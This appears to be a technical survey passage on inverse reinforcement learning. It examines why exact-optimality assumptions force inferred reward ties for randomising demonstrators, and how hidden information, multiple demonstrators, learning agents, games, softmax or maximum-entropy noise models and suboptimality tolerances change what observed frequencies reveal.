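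Afriat's theorem generalises this reasoning. For N observations it gives N² linear inequalities in 2N unknowns, which have a solution if and only if some increasing utility explains the data. A solution also yields a concave, piecewise linear utility. The analyst recovers a set of utility functions, each of which ranks bundles without fixing a scale. The test can fail, unlike exact consistency in a single environment. For example, it fails if an agent chooses bundle A when B was cheaper and B when A was cheaper. With only one observation, the test always succeeds and the reconstructed utility is linear, so it contains the forced tie.

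### Information the observer does not have

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is better for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include blood pressure. A standard analysis might assign B the higher reward and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. If the reward must instead make every recorded decision optimal, it has to rate the treatments as equally good for every patient, and an agent trained on it could give A to all of them.

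Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies are hard to explain to healthcare practitioners because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. When records show doctors treating apparently identical patients differently, missing information is often a more natural explanation than deliberate randomisation.

The same thing can happen in the two-state process. Suppose a light in state 1 is green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of everything else. Staying earns 1 if the light is green, moving earns 1 if it is red, and the wrong action earns 0. In state 2, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. The demonstrator follows the light and earns 1 at every step. It always strictly prefers the correct action, because that action has a value of 2 and the wrong one has a value of 1. An observer who does not record the light sees the demonstrator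 stay on 70% of its visits to state 1.

If the observer adds the light to the state, the demonstrator's policy becomes deterministic and the forced tie disappears. Without the light, the visit frequencies do not determine the return. An imitator who stayed with probability 0.7 regardless of the light would have the same visit frequencies as the demonstrator, but would choose correctly only 58% of the time in state 1 (0.7² + 0.3²). Its normalised return would be about 0.68 instead of 1.

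In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver reacts to the deceleration of the car in front, but the dataset does not record that deceleration. The deceleration affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars, so an imitator trained with standard methods may not perform as well as the driver. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables that the expert sees from noise that the expert does not see. Both can make a recorded action look random, but only the variables the expert sees can be reasons for its choice.

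Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information is needed to make the recorded actions look optimal, without trying to recover the missing variable itself. Their model has one reward shared by all episodes, plus an adjustment for each episode. The algorithm first fits the shared reward alone and freezes it, then looks for the smallest adjustments that bring the actions close enough to an optimal policy. Large enough adjustments can fit any record by encoding the whole sequence of actions, so the informative result is how large they need to be. If the analyst accepted ties as an explanation, the zero reward would fit every record and the required size would always be zero. Their model avoids this because it counts a tie as a poor prediction of which action the doctor took.

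In tests on simulated navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data, the adjustments were larger when more information was missing, and they separated trajectories by their hidden context. The method assumes that the doctors are near-optimal. An analyst who trusts the records more than the doctors would read a large adjustment as a sign that the doctors made mistakes.

### Several demonstrators in one dataset

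Suppose 7/13 of a group stay in state 1 forever, and the other 6/13 move to state 2 at once and stay there. The first subgroup values only staying in state 1 and the second values only staying in state 2, so everyone has a strict preference. The group's average occupancy measure equals that of the 70/30 demonstrator. Exact consistency therefore implies a tie between staying in state 1 and moving to state 2, even though no member of the group is indifferent.

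To avoid forced indifference when combining several demonstrators, the analyst has to allow different people to have different rewards. Analysing each person separately is not enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct a feasible set of rewards for each demonstrator and keep only the rewards in every set. If the analyst assumes everyone is exactly optimal, this gives the same result as pooling, because a reward makes an average of two occupancy measures optimal if and only if it makes both optimal.

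The group's trajectories still differ from those of a 70/30 randomiser, who leaves state 1 at the first step or not at all in only about 33% of ten-step recordings (0.3 + 0.7¹⁰). The chance that ten of the randomiser's recordings would all fit this pattern is about 1 in 69,000. But with only one recording of each person, an observer can't tell whether people have fixed habits or each tossed a coin at the start. Only repeated recordings of the same people can show this.

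Methods for this problem go back at least to 2011, when Babes and colleagues grouped trajectories by the reward that best explained them (*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, 2026). Later researchers used a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that does not fix the number of groups in advance. Mone and Oliehoek (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual order. Their neural network first learns which trajectories resemble each other, then sorts them into clusters, then learns one reward per cluster. They report better clustering and rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier method that also needs to know the number of groups. In the example, a correct clustering produces two groups that each take only one action in each state they visit, so neither has a forced tie.

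One person can also change goals during a recording, as when a driver heading to work remembers an errand and turns round. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assumes each step follows one of K rewards, with some noise in the choice, and recovers both the rewards and the goal at each step.

Adding rewards always makes it easier to explain randomness without indifference. If every trajectory had its own reward, almost no demonstrator would appear indifferent. Someone who did not care whether to stay or move would look like several people with strong, opposite preferences. So a clustering method can correct a mistaken inference of indifference, but it can also hide real indifference.

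### Demonstrators who are still learning

An agent that doesn't yet know the rewards has to try different actions. Suppose it moved to state 2 in the first 6/13 of its recorded episodes, found no reward there, and stayed in state 1 in all later ones. The average of the recordings is again the occupancy measure of the 70/30 demonstrator, but the tie is again false because the agent was never indifferent. It moved at first because it expected to learn something, and stopped once it had.

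An agent that learns by careful experiment can appear to randomise partly because the observer can't see its beliefs. If the recorded state included those beliefs, the observer would see one action under the early beliefs and another under the later ones. Many learning agents also explore at random, which hidden beliefs don't explain. The random action can be worse than the usual one, even by the agent's own estimate, and the agent accepts the loss to gain information.

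The order of the episodes can tell the observer more than their average. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, recover the reward from a sequence of policies, on the assumption that the agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its return fastest. For the two-state agent, let p be the probability of staying in state 1. The normalised return changes with p at a rate of

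2/(2−p)² × [ r(1, stay) − ½ (r(1, move) + r(2, stay)) ].

The square bracket is the difference between the two sides of the tie. If p is stable at 0.7, the bracket is zero and the tie holds. If p is rising, the bracket is positive and the agent is better off staying. Suppose p goes from 0.70 to 0.71 in one update and the learning rate, which converts the slope into a change of policy, is 0.1. The slope is then 0.1 and the bracket is about 0.085. The same change in p with a learning rate of 0.01 would make the bracket ten times as large, so the observer needs to know the learning rate to measure the strength of the preference.

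*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a known, small learning rate for this reason. It uses only recorded states and actions, so it must also estimate the changing policy from them. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph covers agents that follow noisy estimates of the gradient. The observer receives the points the agent visits and the noisy gradients there, and uses an adaptive algorithm to estimate the whole expected reward function while the agent is still learning.

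All of these methods work only if the agent learns in the way they assume. An agent that jumped from one policy to another after reading a manual would give misleading gradients.

### Opponents

In a game against an opponent, a demonstrator that randomises can actually be indifferent between its actions. Suppose a courier can send a load by road, where it is worth 3, or by river, where it is worth 7. A thief who wants to keep the courier's earnings as low as possible watches one route and takes any load sent along it, leaving the courier with nothing.

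A courier who always chose the river would soon lose every load to the thief. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the courier takes the road with probability 0.7 and the river with probability 0.3. The thief watches the road with probability 0.3 and the river with probability 0.7. The courier then earns an average of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 by road and 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 by river.

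An observer can treat the thief's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. The courier then faces an ordinary decision process in which its two actions have equal value, as complementary slackness requires. The thief's strategy creates this tie, so it doesn't show that the courier values the two loads equally. Without the thief, the courier would strictly prefer the river.

The tie also doesn't explain why the courier chooses 70/30. Against a thief who never changes strategy, any other split would also earn 2.1. The courier needs 70/30 because it makes the thief indifferent between the routes. If the thief watches the road, the courier earns 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and if it watches the river, the courier earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In a mixed equilibrium of two players with two options each, a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs.

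For this reason, the probabilities give information about rewards in a game, whereas they do not affect the feasible reward set of a single agent. An observer who knows that the thief's gain is the courier's loss, and that an intercepted load is worth nothing to the courier, can infer from the 70/30 split that the loads' values are in the ratio 3 to 7. The load sent less often is more valuable, so an observer who took frequent choices as a sign of high value would rank the two loads the wrong way round.

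With very many players, each has almost no influence on the others, and the game becomes a mean-field game. Suppose a short road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus a delay that is proportional to the share of drivers on it and reaches 30 minutes if everybody uses it. A long road always takes 31 minutes. If 70% of the drivers take the short road, both roads take 31 minutes and no driver can do better by switching. The observer can correctly infer that the roads are equally fast at present, but not that the drivers would be indifferent between them if the short road were empty.

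A 2022 theorem by Geist and colleagues shows that every concave objective F corresponds to a mean-field game in which each agent's reward is the gradient ∇F(d). Çelikok and colleagues use this theorem, so their inverse method covers both concave objectives and mean-field games. The method looks for reward functions R(s,a,d), which may depend on the population's behaviour, and accepts those under which the observed policy has zero exploitability. Exploitability is the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy while the population continues to behave as observed. To compute it for a candidate reward, the analyst solves one ordinary decision process and evaluates the observed policy in it.

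The result is a set of rewards that explain the behaviour as an equilibrium. Since d can take infinitely many values, the analyst has to choose a family of reward functions in advance, such as travel times that rise in proportion to traffic. Data from a single equilibrium show only the rewards at the observed d. In the road example, the data would show that both roads take equally long when 70% of drivers use the short one, but the analyst would need data from a day with lighter traffic to find out how much of the 31 minutes is due to congestion.

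## What do the same frequencies say if choice is assumed to be noisy?

The proof of the forced tie also requires the demonstrator to optimise exactly. The main rival model, softmax choice, drops this condition and assumes that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes, but better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where the temperature α > 0 sets the amount of noise. At a low temperature the best action has nearly all the probability, and at a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely.

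Under softmax choice, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(gap/α), where the gap is the difference between their action values. The two-state demonstrator's 70/30 split in state 1 then implies that staying is worth α ln(7/3), or about 0.85α, more than moving. If the demonstrator is instead assumed to be exactly optimal, the gap is zero.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues, is another way to derive softmax choice. It selects the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among all policies that match chosen averages of the observed behaviour. In the version for processes with random transitions, called maximum causal entropy, the selected policy is a softmax policy.

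### The reward formula

Suppose an agent receives r(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) at each step instead of r(s,a). The added bonus is larger for less likely actions, and its average over the agent's choices is α times the entropy of the policy in that state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), work out which rewards are consistent with such an agent's behaviour.

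Let v(s) be the highest value the agent can get from state s, including the bonuses, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'). In state s the agent chooses probabilities that maximise the sum over actions of π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s)]. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) must be the same for every action. This common number is v(s). Solving for π gives

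π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/α),

which is softmax choice. Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of Q gives the reward:

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function v, this is the only reward for which that policy is optimal and v is the value function.

To apply the formula to the two-state demonstrator, suppose for now that staying is the only action in state 2. With α = 1, v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 2, the rewards are 0.143 for staying in state 1, −1.204 for moving and 1 for staying in state 2. In state 1, staying then has value 0.143 + 0.5 = 0.643 and moving has value −1.204 + 1 = −0.204. The gap is 0.847, for which softmax choice reproduces the 70/30 frequencies.

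The actions still tie at any temperature, but under the entropy-adjusted reward r − α ln π. Subtracting α ln π(a|s) from both sides of the formula leaves only potential shaping on the right, under which all actions are equally good. The bonus −α ln π is 1.204α for moving, the less likely action, and 0.357α for staying, and the difference exactly offsets the gap of 0.847α. The bonus makes the agent's objective concave in its visit frequencies, so this demonstrator also strictly prefers its own mixture to any pure policy.

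### An action the demonstrator never plays

In the original process, the demonstrator could leave state 2 but never does. The formula then contains α ln 0, so moving from state 2 would need a reward of minus infinity. No finite reward fits the demonstrator exactly if choice is noisy, whereas the feasible set under exact optimality is never empty.

The theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour covers both exactly optimal and noisy choice. If the agent maximises reward minus a convex penalty on its visit frequencies, the rewards consistent with its behaviour are those in the feasible set under exact optimality, each shifted by the gradient of the penalty. With the entropy penalty, the gradient is α ln π, which tends to minus infinity as an action's probability approaches zero, so no optimal policy omits an action.

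Other penalties allow an action to have zero probability. In an example with one state and two actions that earn 0 and 2, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that the entropy penalty gives the worse action a probability of 0.12, while a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities gives it zero. If this quadratic penalty has strength c, a 70/30 split implies a reward gap of 0.4c between the two actions. An action that the demonstrator never plays must be worse by at least c, whereas the entropy penalty would imply an infinite gap.

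With a finite record, the observer cannot tell a zero probability from a small one. Suppose the demonstrator stays on all 300 visits to state 2. If the probability of moving were above about 1%, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. The gap is then probably at least α ln 99, or 4.6α. Each hundredfold increase in visits without a move adds another 4.6α to this bound.

Under softmax choice, one mistaken press in 100 suggests a strong preference for the usual action, again of about 4.6α, instead of creating a false tie.

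### From softmax choice back to the tie

As α goes to zero with the policy held fixed, α ln π(a|s) vanishes for every played action. The rewards of the played pairs become pure shaping, which gives the forced tie. An unplayed action can keep a positive slack ξ in the limit if its probability shrinks as exp(−ξ/α). Then α ln π(a|s) equals −ξ at every temperature, and the formula becomes the one for exactly consistent rewards. With ξ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, this probability is about one in three million.

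The limit is different if the reward stays fixed as the temperature α falls. Suppose two buttons return the demonstrator to the same screen, and pressing the left one is worth 0.847 more. The demonstrator presses left 70% of the time at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 it presses right only about once in 4,800 times. At zero temperature, as Cao and colleagues note, the problem becomes the classical one, where the agent takes a best action. The 70/30 split can therefore persist as the temperature approaches zero only if the gap in value between the buttons also shrinks to zero.

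When actions tie, softmax choice predicts a particular split, whereas exact optimality allows any. For two buttons with equal rewards, the split is 50/50. In the two-state process with no exit from state 2, the reward that illustrated the forced tie was 0.5 for staying in state 1, 0 for moving and 1 for staying in state 2. In state 1, an agent with the entropy bonus stays 61.8% of the time under this reward, whatever the temperature, because staying lets it randomise again at the next step and collect another bonus.

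### Two versions of softmax choice

In maximum causal entropy, the value of an action includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to earn later, which Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves out. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start from a prior over rewards, treat each observed action as a softmax choice among ordinary optimal action values, and compute a posterior over rewards. A prior that bounds the rewards also keeps the value gap for a never-played action finite.

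The Bayesian version has a simple connection to exact optimality. Its rewards have the form

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − α ln( π_max(s)/π(a|s) ),

where v is the ordinary optimal value and π_max(s) is the probability of the most likely action in state s. This is the formula for exactly consistent rewards with the slack filled in. For the two-state demonstrator, moving out of state 1 has a slack of 0.85α instead of zero.

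The maximum-entropy and Bayesian versions can imply opposite preferences. Suppose again that state 2 has no exit, and set v to zero in the maximum-entropy formula, which does not affect the ranking of policies. Staying in state 1 then has a reward of −0.357α, moving has −1.204α, and staying in state 2 has 0. An agent that ignores the entropy bonus gets −0.357α/(1−γ) if it stays in state 1 forever and −1.204α if it moves at once. With γ = 0.5, staying is better. With γ = 0.9, staying gives −3.57α, so moving is better, although the demonstrator stays 70% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy version, the demonstrator stays partly for the bonuses it will earn by randomising again. At γ = 0.9, it would have to stay more than about 83.5% of the time for the recovered reward to favour staying. The Bayesian version makes staying 0.85α better at every discount factor.

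Cao and colleagues point out that some methods make a related, implicit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic. These methods make the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. Each action's probability is then proportional to exp(r(s,a)), as if the value function were constant and α were 1.

### Shocks the analyst cannot see

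Economists derive softmax choice from a demonstrator that makes no mistakes. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models a maintenance manager who decides each month whether to replace the engines of a bus fleet. The analyst sees each engine's mileage and the manager's decision, but the manager also sees circumstances missing from the records, which the model represents as a random shock to the payoff of each action.

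Before each choice, the agent sees a shock ε(a) for every action and takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale α, the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, so the agent stays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/α)). This is softmax choice with temperature α. A probability of 0.7 again implies a gap of 0.85α. The temperature measures how much the hidden circumstances affect the choice.

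A tie at the moment of choice has probability zero, because the shocks would have to differ by exactly the gap. The agent strictly prefers to stay on 70% of visits to state 1 and strictly prefers to move on the rest. The shocks play the same role as the unrecorded light in the earlier example, but here the analyst assumes their distribution instead of measuring them.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that an analyst can calculate differences in value from observed choice probabilities without solving the agent's problem for each candidate reward. With Gumbel shocks, the difference in value between actions a and b in state s is α ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). To recover rewards from these differences, economists usually fix the reward of one reference action in each state. If both stay actions in the two-state process have reward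 0, then v(1) = −2α ln 0.7 = 0.71α, v(2) = 0, and moving out of state 1 has a reward of −0.49α. If staying in state 2 has a reward of 1 instead, the reward for moving falls by 1.

The assumed distribution matters most for rare actions. An action that the demonstrator takes once in a million choices is worse by about 7.6 standard deviations of the shock difference if the shocks are Gumbel, but by only about 4.8 if they are normal. For a 70/30 split between two actions, the gaps are 0.47 and 0.52, respectively.

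### What the frequencies leave open

Softmax choice does not identify the reward either. Cao and colleagues count |S||A| reward entries but only |S|(|A|−1) independent action probabilities, which leaves the |S| values of v free. Exact optimality leaves the same number of free dimensions for a fully mixed demonstrator. However, the set of rewards consistent with softmax choice is shifted by α ln π, so it contains no reward under which all policies are equally good, unless the demonstrator's probabilities happen to fit one.

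The policy does not determine the temperature α either, because multiplying r, v and α by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a careful demonstrator with a slight preference from an erratic one with a strong preference. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows α.

Observing the same demonstrator in a second environment can determine v up to a constant. Suppose staying in state 2 earns 1, everything else earns 0, and α = 1. With the original transitions, including the exit from state 2, a softmax demonstrator stays 41.4% of the time in state 1 and 79.4% in state 2. If moving out of state 1 fails half the time, it stays 44.8% and 80.5% of the time. Because each reward must be the same in both environments, the observer can use just the equations for the two stay actions and for moving out of state 1 to find that v(2) is 0.70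 higher than v(1) in the original process. It follows that staying in state 2 earns 1 more than staying in state 1, which is correct. Under exact optimality, a fully mixed demonstrator in these two environments revealed only a constant reward.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two environments that differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. They warn that errors in the estimated policies can have a large effect if the equations are nearly degenerate. In the example, an estimate of 45.8% instead of 44.8% changes the recovered difference from 1 to about 1.1.

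*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a small error can reverse the recovered reward. Two experts act in a two-state process, earning 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The condition for identifying the reward holds for every positive β. Yet a reward with the opposite sign fits the first expert exactly and the second with a shortfall of order β, because the experts have almost no influence over where they go. In a new environment where actions do control the next state, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls short by about 4.81 under the true one. Earning 1 at every step would total 10 at the paper's discount factor of 0.9. The paper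 therefore measures the difference between two transition laws by the angles between their spaces of shaping rewards.

A deadline can replace the second environment if the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the reward at the end. Suppose the two-state process lasts two steps and nothing follows. At the last step, the odds of staying in state 1 depend only on the immediate rewards. At the first step, they also depend on the values of the two states, so the change in the odds reveals the difference between v(1) and v(2). Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this works in general.

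Restricting the reward to depend only on the state makes the model testable. Staying in state 1 and moving from state 2 both lead to state 1, and with a state-only reward an action's advantage depends only on the next state. A softmax demonstrator who stays in state 1 with probability 0.7 must therefore move from state 2 with probability 0.7. State 1 is then better than state 2 by 1.69α, whereas exact optimality makes the two states equal. No state-only reward fits a demonstrator who moves from state 2 with any other probability, which rules out the original demonstrator, who never leaves state 2.

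### When the noise has a different form

Both models can give false results, as four demonstrators with the two buttons illustrate.

| Left/right presses | What the demonstrator values | Inference under exact optimality | Inference under softmax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Prefers left, chooses by softmax | Equal | Left better by 0.85α |
| 90/10 | Indifferent, presses left out of habit | Equal | Left better by 2.2α |
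| 99/1 | Prefers left, slips on 1% of presses | Equal | Left better by 4.6α |
| 100/0 | Indifferent, always presses left | Left at least as good | Left better without limit |

For the indifferent demonstrator who presses left 90% of the time, assuming exact optimality is correct, while assuming softmax choice leads the observer to infer a preference that doesn't exist. More data makes the observer more confident in this false preference. The mistake does no harm while the rewards stay the same, because either choice is optimal for this demonstrator. But if pressing left starts to carry a penalty of 1 and the observer assumes α = 1, the recovered reward still favours left by 1.2 after the penalty. An agent trained on it therefore keeps pressing left and gets 1 less each time than it would by pressing right.

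In the slip case, an observer who assumes softmax choice identifies the better button but not the size of the preference. Worse mistakes are rarer under softmax choice, so the observer infers the size of a loss from how rare the mistake is. If a driver takes the wrong motorway exit 1% of the time, the observer infers a loss of 4.6α whether the mistake adds one minute or two hours to the journey.

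Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong in a way that matters. The models they examine are exact optimality, softmax choice over optimal values and maximum causal entropy. The Bayesian formula above shows why the softmax model tolerates some errors. Its slack is zero for the most likely action in each state, so that action is optimal under the recovered reward, whatever the temperature. If the demonstrator's most frequent actions are exactly its optimal ones, an observer with the wrong noise model still recovers a reward with the right optimal policies. The habitual button-presser does not meet this condition, because both of its actions are optimal but it takes one more often. The maximum-entropy model lacks this tolerance, as the 70/30 demonstrator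 at γ = 0.9 shows.

An inferred reward can give the right optimal policy and still be badly wrong in other respects. Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. They are more optimistic about ordinary cases, and identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error.

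Noise helps the observer if the noise model is correct. An optimal demonstrator with three unequal buttons presses only the best one, which gives no information about the other two. A softmax demonstrator that presses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time reveals that the first is better than the second by 1.7α and the second better than the third by 1.1α. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent different kinds of irrationality as changes to the Bellman equation. They find that an irrational demonstrator can convey more about its reward than a rational one if the observer models the irrationality correctly, but that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

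### Papers that assume both models

A softmax policy gives every action positive probability. If it is also exactly optimal for the same reward without an entropy bonus, then all actions in each visited state must be equally good, and no policy is better than another from there. A paper therefore contradicts itself if it assumes both and also assumes that the demonstrator has real preferences. Two recent papers come close to doing this.

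*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns a reward from fixed recordings. Its theory assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy with full support. A lemma then states that the expert's action has the highest action value in each visited state, and a theorem concludes that no policy has a higher expected discounted return than the expert's. But the expert takes every action with some probability, so the lemma makes all action values equal. Since a softmax policy with equal action values is uniform, the theorem holds only for an expert that chooses uniformly at random. The algorithm uses softmax choice throughout, and including the entropy bonus in the return would fix the theorem's conclusion.

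Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, start from an expert that is exactly optimal given how the population behaves. They select the highest-entropy policy that matches the expert's state frequencies and average features. They prove that this policy is also exactly optimal, because the reward is linear in the features and the policy therefore earns the same as the expert. They compute it by solving a dual problem whose solution gives every action positive probability. A policy can have both properties only if all actions tie under the expert's reward. Otherwise the dual problem has no minimum at finite parameters, and the algorithm can only approach the expert's policy.

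In one of the numerical examples, a computer's malware infection has ten severity levels. Repair resets it to the lowest level, and without repair it moves at random to the same or a worse level. The expert always repairs at severity 0.5 or higher and never below that. The matching conditions determine the repair probability at each level in turn, so only the expert's own policy satisfies them. After 80,000 steps, the fitted policy repairs at severity 0.5 with probability 0.86 instead of 1.

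In the other example, consumers stay with a service provider or switch, and the expert again takes one action per state. In each of the four states, the fitted policy gives the action the expert doesn't take a probability between 0.002 and 0.065, lowest in the most visited state and highest in the least visited. Further training would push all four probabilities towards zero, so the gaps inferred from them depend partly on how long the algorithm ran and how often the expert visited each state.

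## Does allowing slight suboptimality remove the tie?

An observer can allow for an imperfect demonstrator by assuming only that the demonstrator's normalised return is within a suboptimality tolerance ε of the best possible return, without assuming softmax choice or any other form of noise. The played actions then no longer have to tie, but how often the demonstrator plays each one limits how much their values can differ.

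### How the shortfall adds up

The linear programming proof of the tie already contains a formula for the shortfall, as a sum of slacks weighted by visit frequencies. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues write it with the optimal value function v, so that each slack is the loss from taking an action once and acting optimally afterwards:

shortfall = Σ d(s,a) × [ v(s) − Q(s,a) ], where the sum runs over all pairs (s,a).

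Exact consistency requires this sum to be zero. With a tolerance, it may be as large as ε. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed ε, and every played action satisfies

v(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ ε/d(s,a).

If only one played action is inferior, its gap can reach this limit. If several are inferior, their gaps, weighted by frequency, can add up to at most ε. With ε = 0.05, one action with a frequency of 0.02 may be worse than the best by 2.5, but ten such actions with equal gaps may each be worse by only 0.25.

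Suppose the rewards in the two-state process are 0.5 for staying in state 1, 0.8 for staying in state 2, and 0 for moving from either state. Staying in state 1 is worth 1 and moving is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so moving is worse by 0.2. The 70/30 demonstrator moves with frequency 3/13, so its shortfall is 0.2 × 3/13, or about 0.046. Exact consistency excludes this reward, but a tolerance of 0.05 allows it.

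The limits depend on how often the demonstrator takes each action. For demonstrators that always stay in state 2 and differ only in how they act in state 1, a tolerance of 0.05 gives the following values.

| Probability of staying in state 1 | Moving may be worse by up to | Staying may be worse by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 0.05 |

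Under exact consistency, all four demonstrators have the same feasible reward set. With a tolerance, the observer can conclude more about actions a demonstrator takes often than about those it takes rarely. The demonstrator in the last row moves out of state 1 on only 1% of visits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving is at most 1.5 worse than staying, so the limit in that row excludes no reward function.

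Softmax choice also makes rare actions look worse. An action that is ten times rarer is worse by a further 2.3α, whereas under a tolerance it may be up to ten times worse or just as good.

### Slips under a tolerance

A tolerance ε removes the abrupt change that a single stray action causes under exact consistency. The demonstrator in the earlier example moves to state 2 and stays there. With ε = 0.05, a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1, 1 for staying in state 2 and −1 for the other state-action pairs remains feasible until the probability that the demonstrator stays in state 1 exceeds about 4.9%.

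The same holds when the true reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, and the demonstrator slips 1% of the time in both states. The demonstrator's normalised return is just under 0.01 below the optimum, so a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the true reward in the set, whereas requiring exact consistency left only potential shaping.

An observer using a frequency threshold ignores rare actions, however large the loss they cause. A tolerance limits the total loss, so one slip with a large loss can use it up. If a driver takes a wrong exit on 1% of trips and loses two hours each time, the average loss is 72 seconds per trip. An observer with a one-minute tolerance would exclude the driver's true reward.

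### Scale and trivial rewards

The tolerance has to be a number, and its meaning depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards in the example by 10 raises the shortfall to 0.46, so the reward is no longer feasible, although the ranking of policies has not changed. Dividing the original rewards by 10 lowers the shortfall to 0.0046.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and point out that the tolerances must be rescaled if the analyst uses another normalisation. Even under this requirement, the analyst can make the shortfall as small as desired by adding a large enough constant to every reward before dividing by the sum. For example, the rewards 0.5, 0, 0.8 and 0 sum to 1.3, and dividing by 1.3 gives a shortfall of 0.036. Adding 1 to each entry before dividing gives a shortfall of 0.009, although both versions rank policies identically.

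A tolerance above zero does not, by itself, exclude any ranking of policies, because every ranking is produced by some reward close enough to the uniform one to be feasible. The tolerance only limits how strong the preferences can be relative to the permitted size of the rewards. The uniform reward and all the other rewards that create the tie remain feasible, as they were under exact consistency. An observer who allows for slight suboptimality can therefore no longer conclude that the played actions are equally good, but cannot conclude that they differ either.

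Additional comparisons can exclude the trivial rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume the analyst knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated margin. Each comparison is a linear constraint on the reward, and the margins add up. If demonstrator A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.05, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.15 under every remaining reward, so the uniform reward is excluded.

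### A relaxed linear program

Kim, Zhang and colleagues include a tolerance in the linear conditions for a feasible reward, so the upper bound on return can differ from the demonstrator's return by up to ε_g. They work with recorded trajectories and know neither the demonstrator's exact frequencies nor the transition rule. They allow this difference because sampling errors could otherwise exclude the true reward, and because the analyst may also want rewards under which the demonstrator is only nearly optimal.

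They prove that, under any reward in the estimated set, the demonstrator is nearly as good as every policy whose frequencies are at most B times the demonstrator's. It falls short of such a policy by at most ε_g, plus sampling terms that shrink as 1/√N for N trajectories, plus (1+B)γ^H for trajectories of length H. A smaller ε_g gives a stronger guarantee, but can leave only trivial rewards in the set.

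The experiments tested the method on random processes with ten states and two actions, where the better action always earned 1.0 and the other 0.9. The demonstrator was designed to take the better action 52% of the time and the worse one 48%, so its true shortfall was 0.048. The method generally recovered the optimal policy's frequencies more accurately than a maximum-likelihood method did, and a tolerance of 0.001/√N did better than 0.01/√N.

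The theorem does not explain this success. The experiments used γ = 0.95, trajectories of 20 steps and B = 100, which make (1+B)γ^H about 36. With rewards between −1 and 1, the normalised shortfall can never exceed 2, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

The tolerances were also far below the demonstrator's true shortfall. With 100 trajectories, the looser tolerance is 0.001. If sampling error is negligible and the gap between the actions is the same in every state, this allows a gap of only about 0.002, while the true gap is 0.1.

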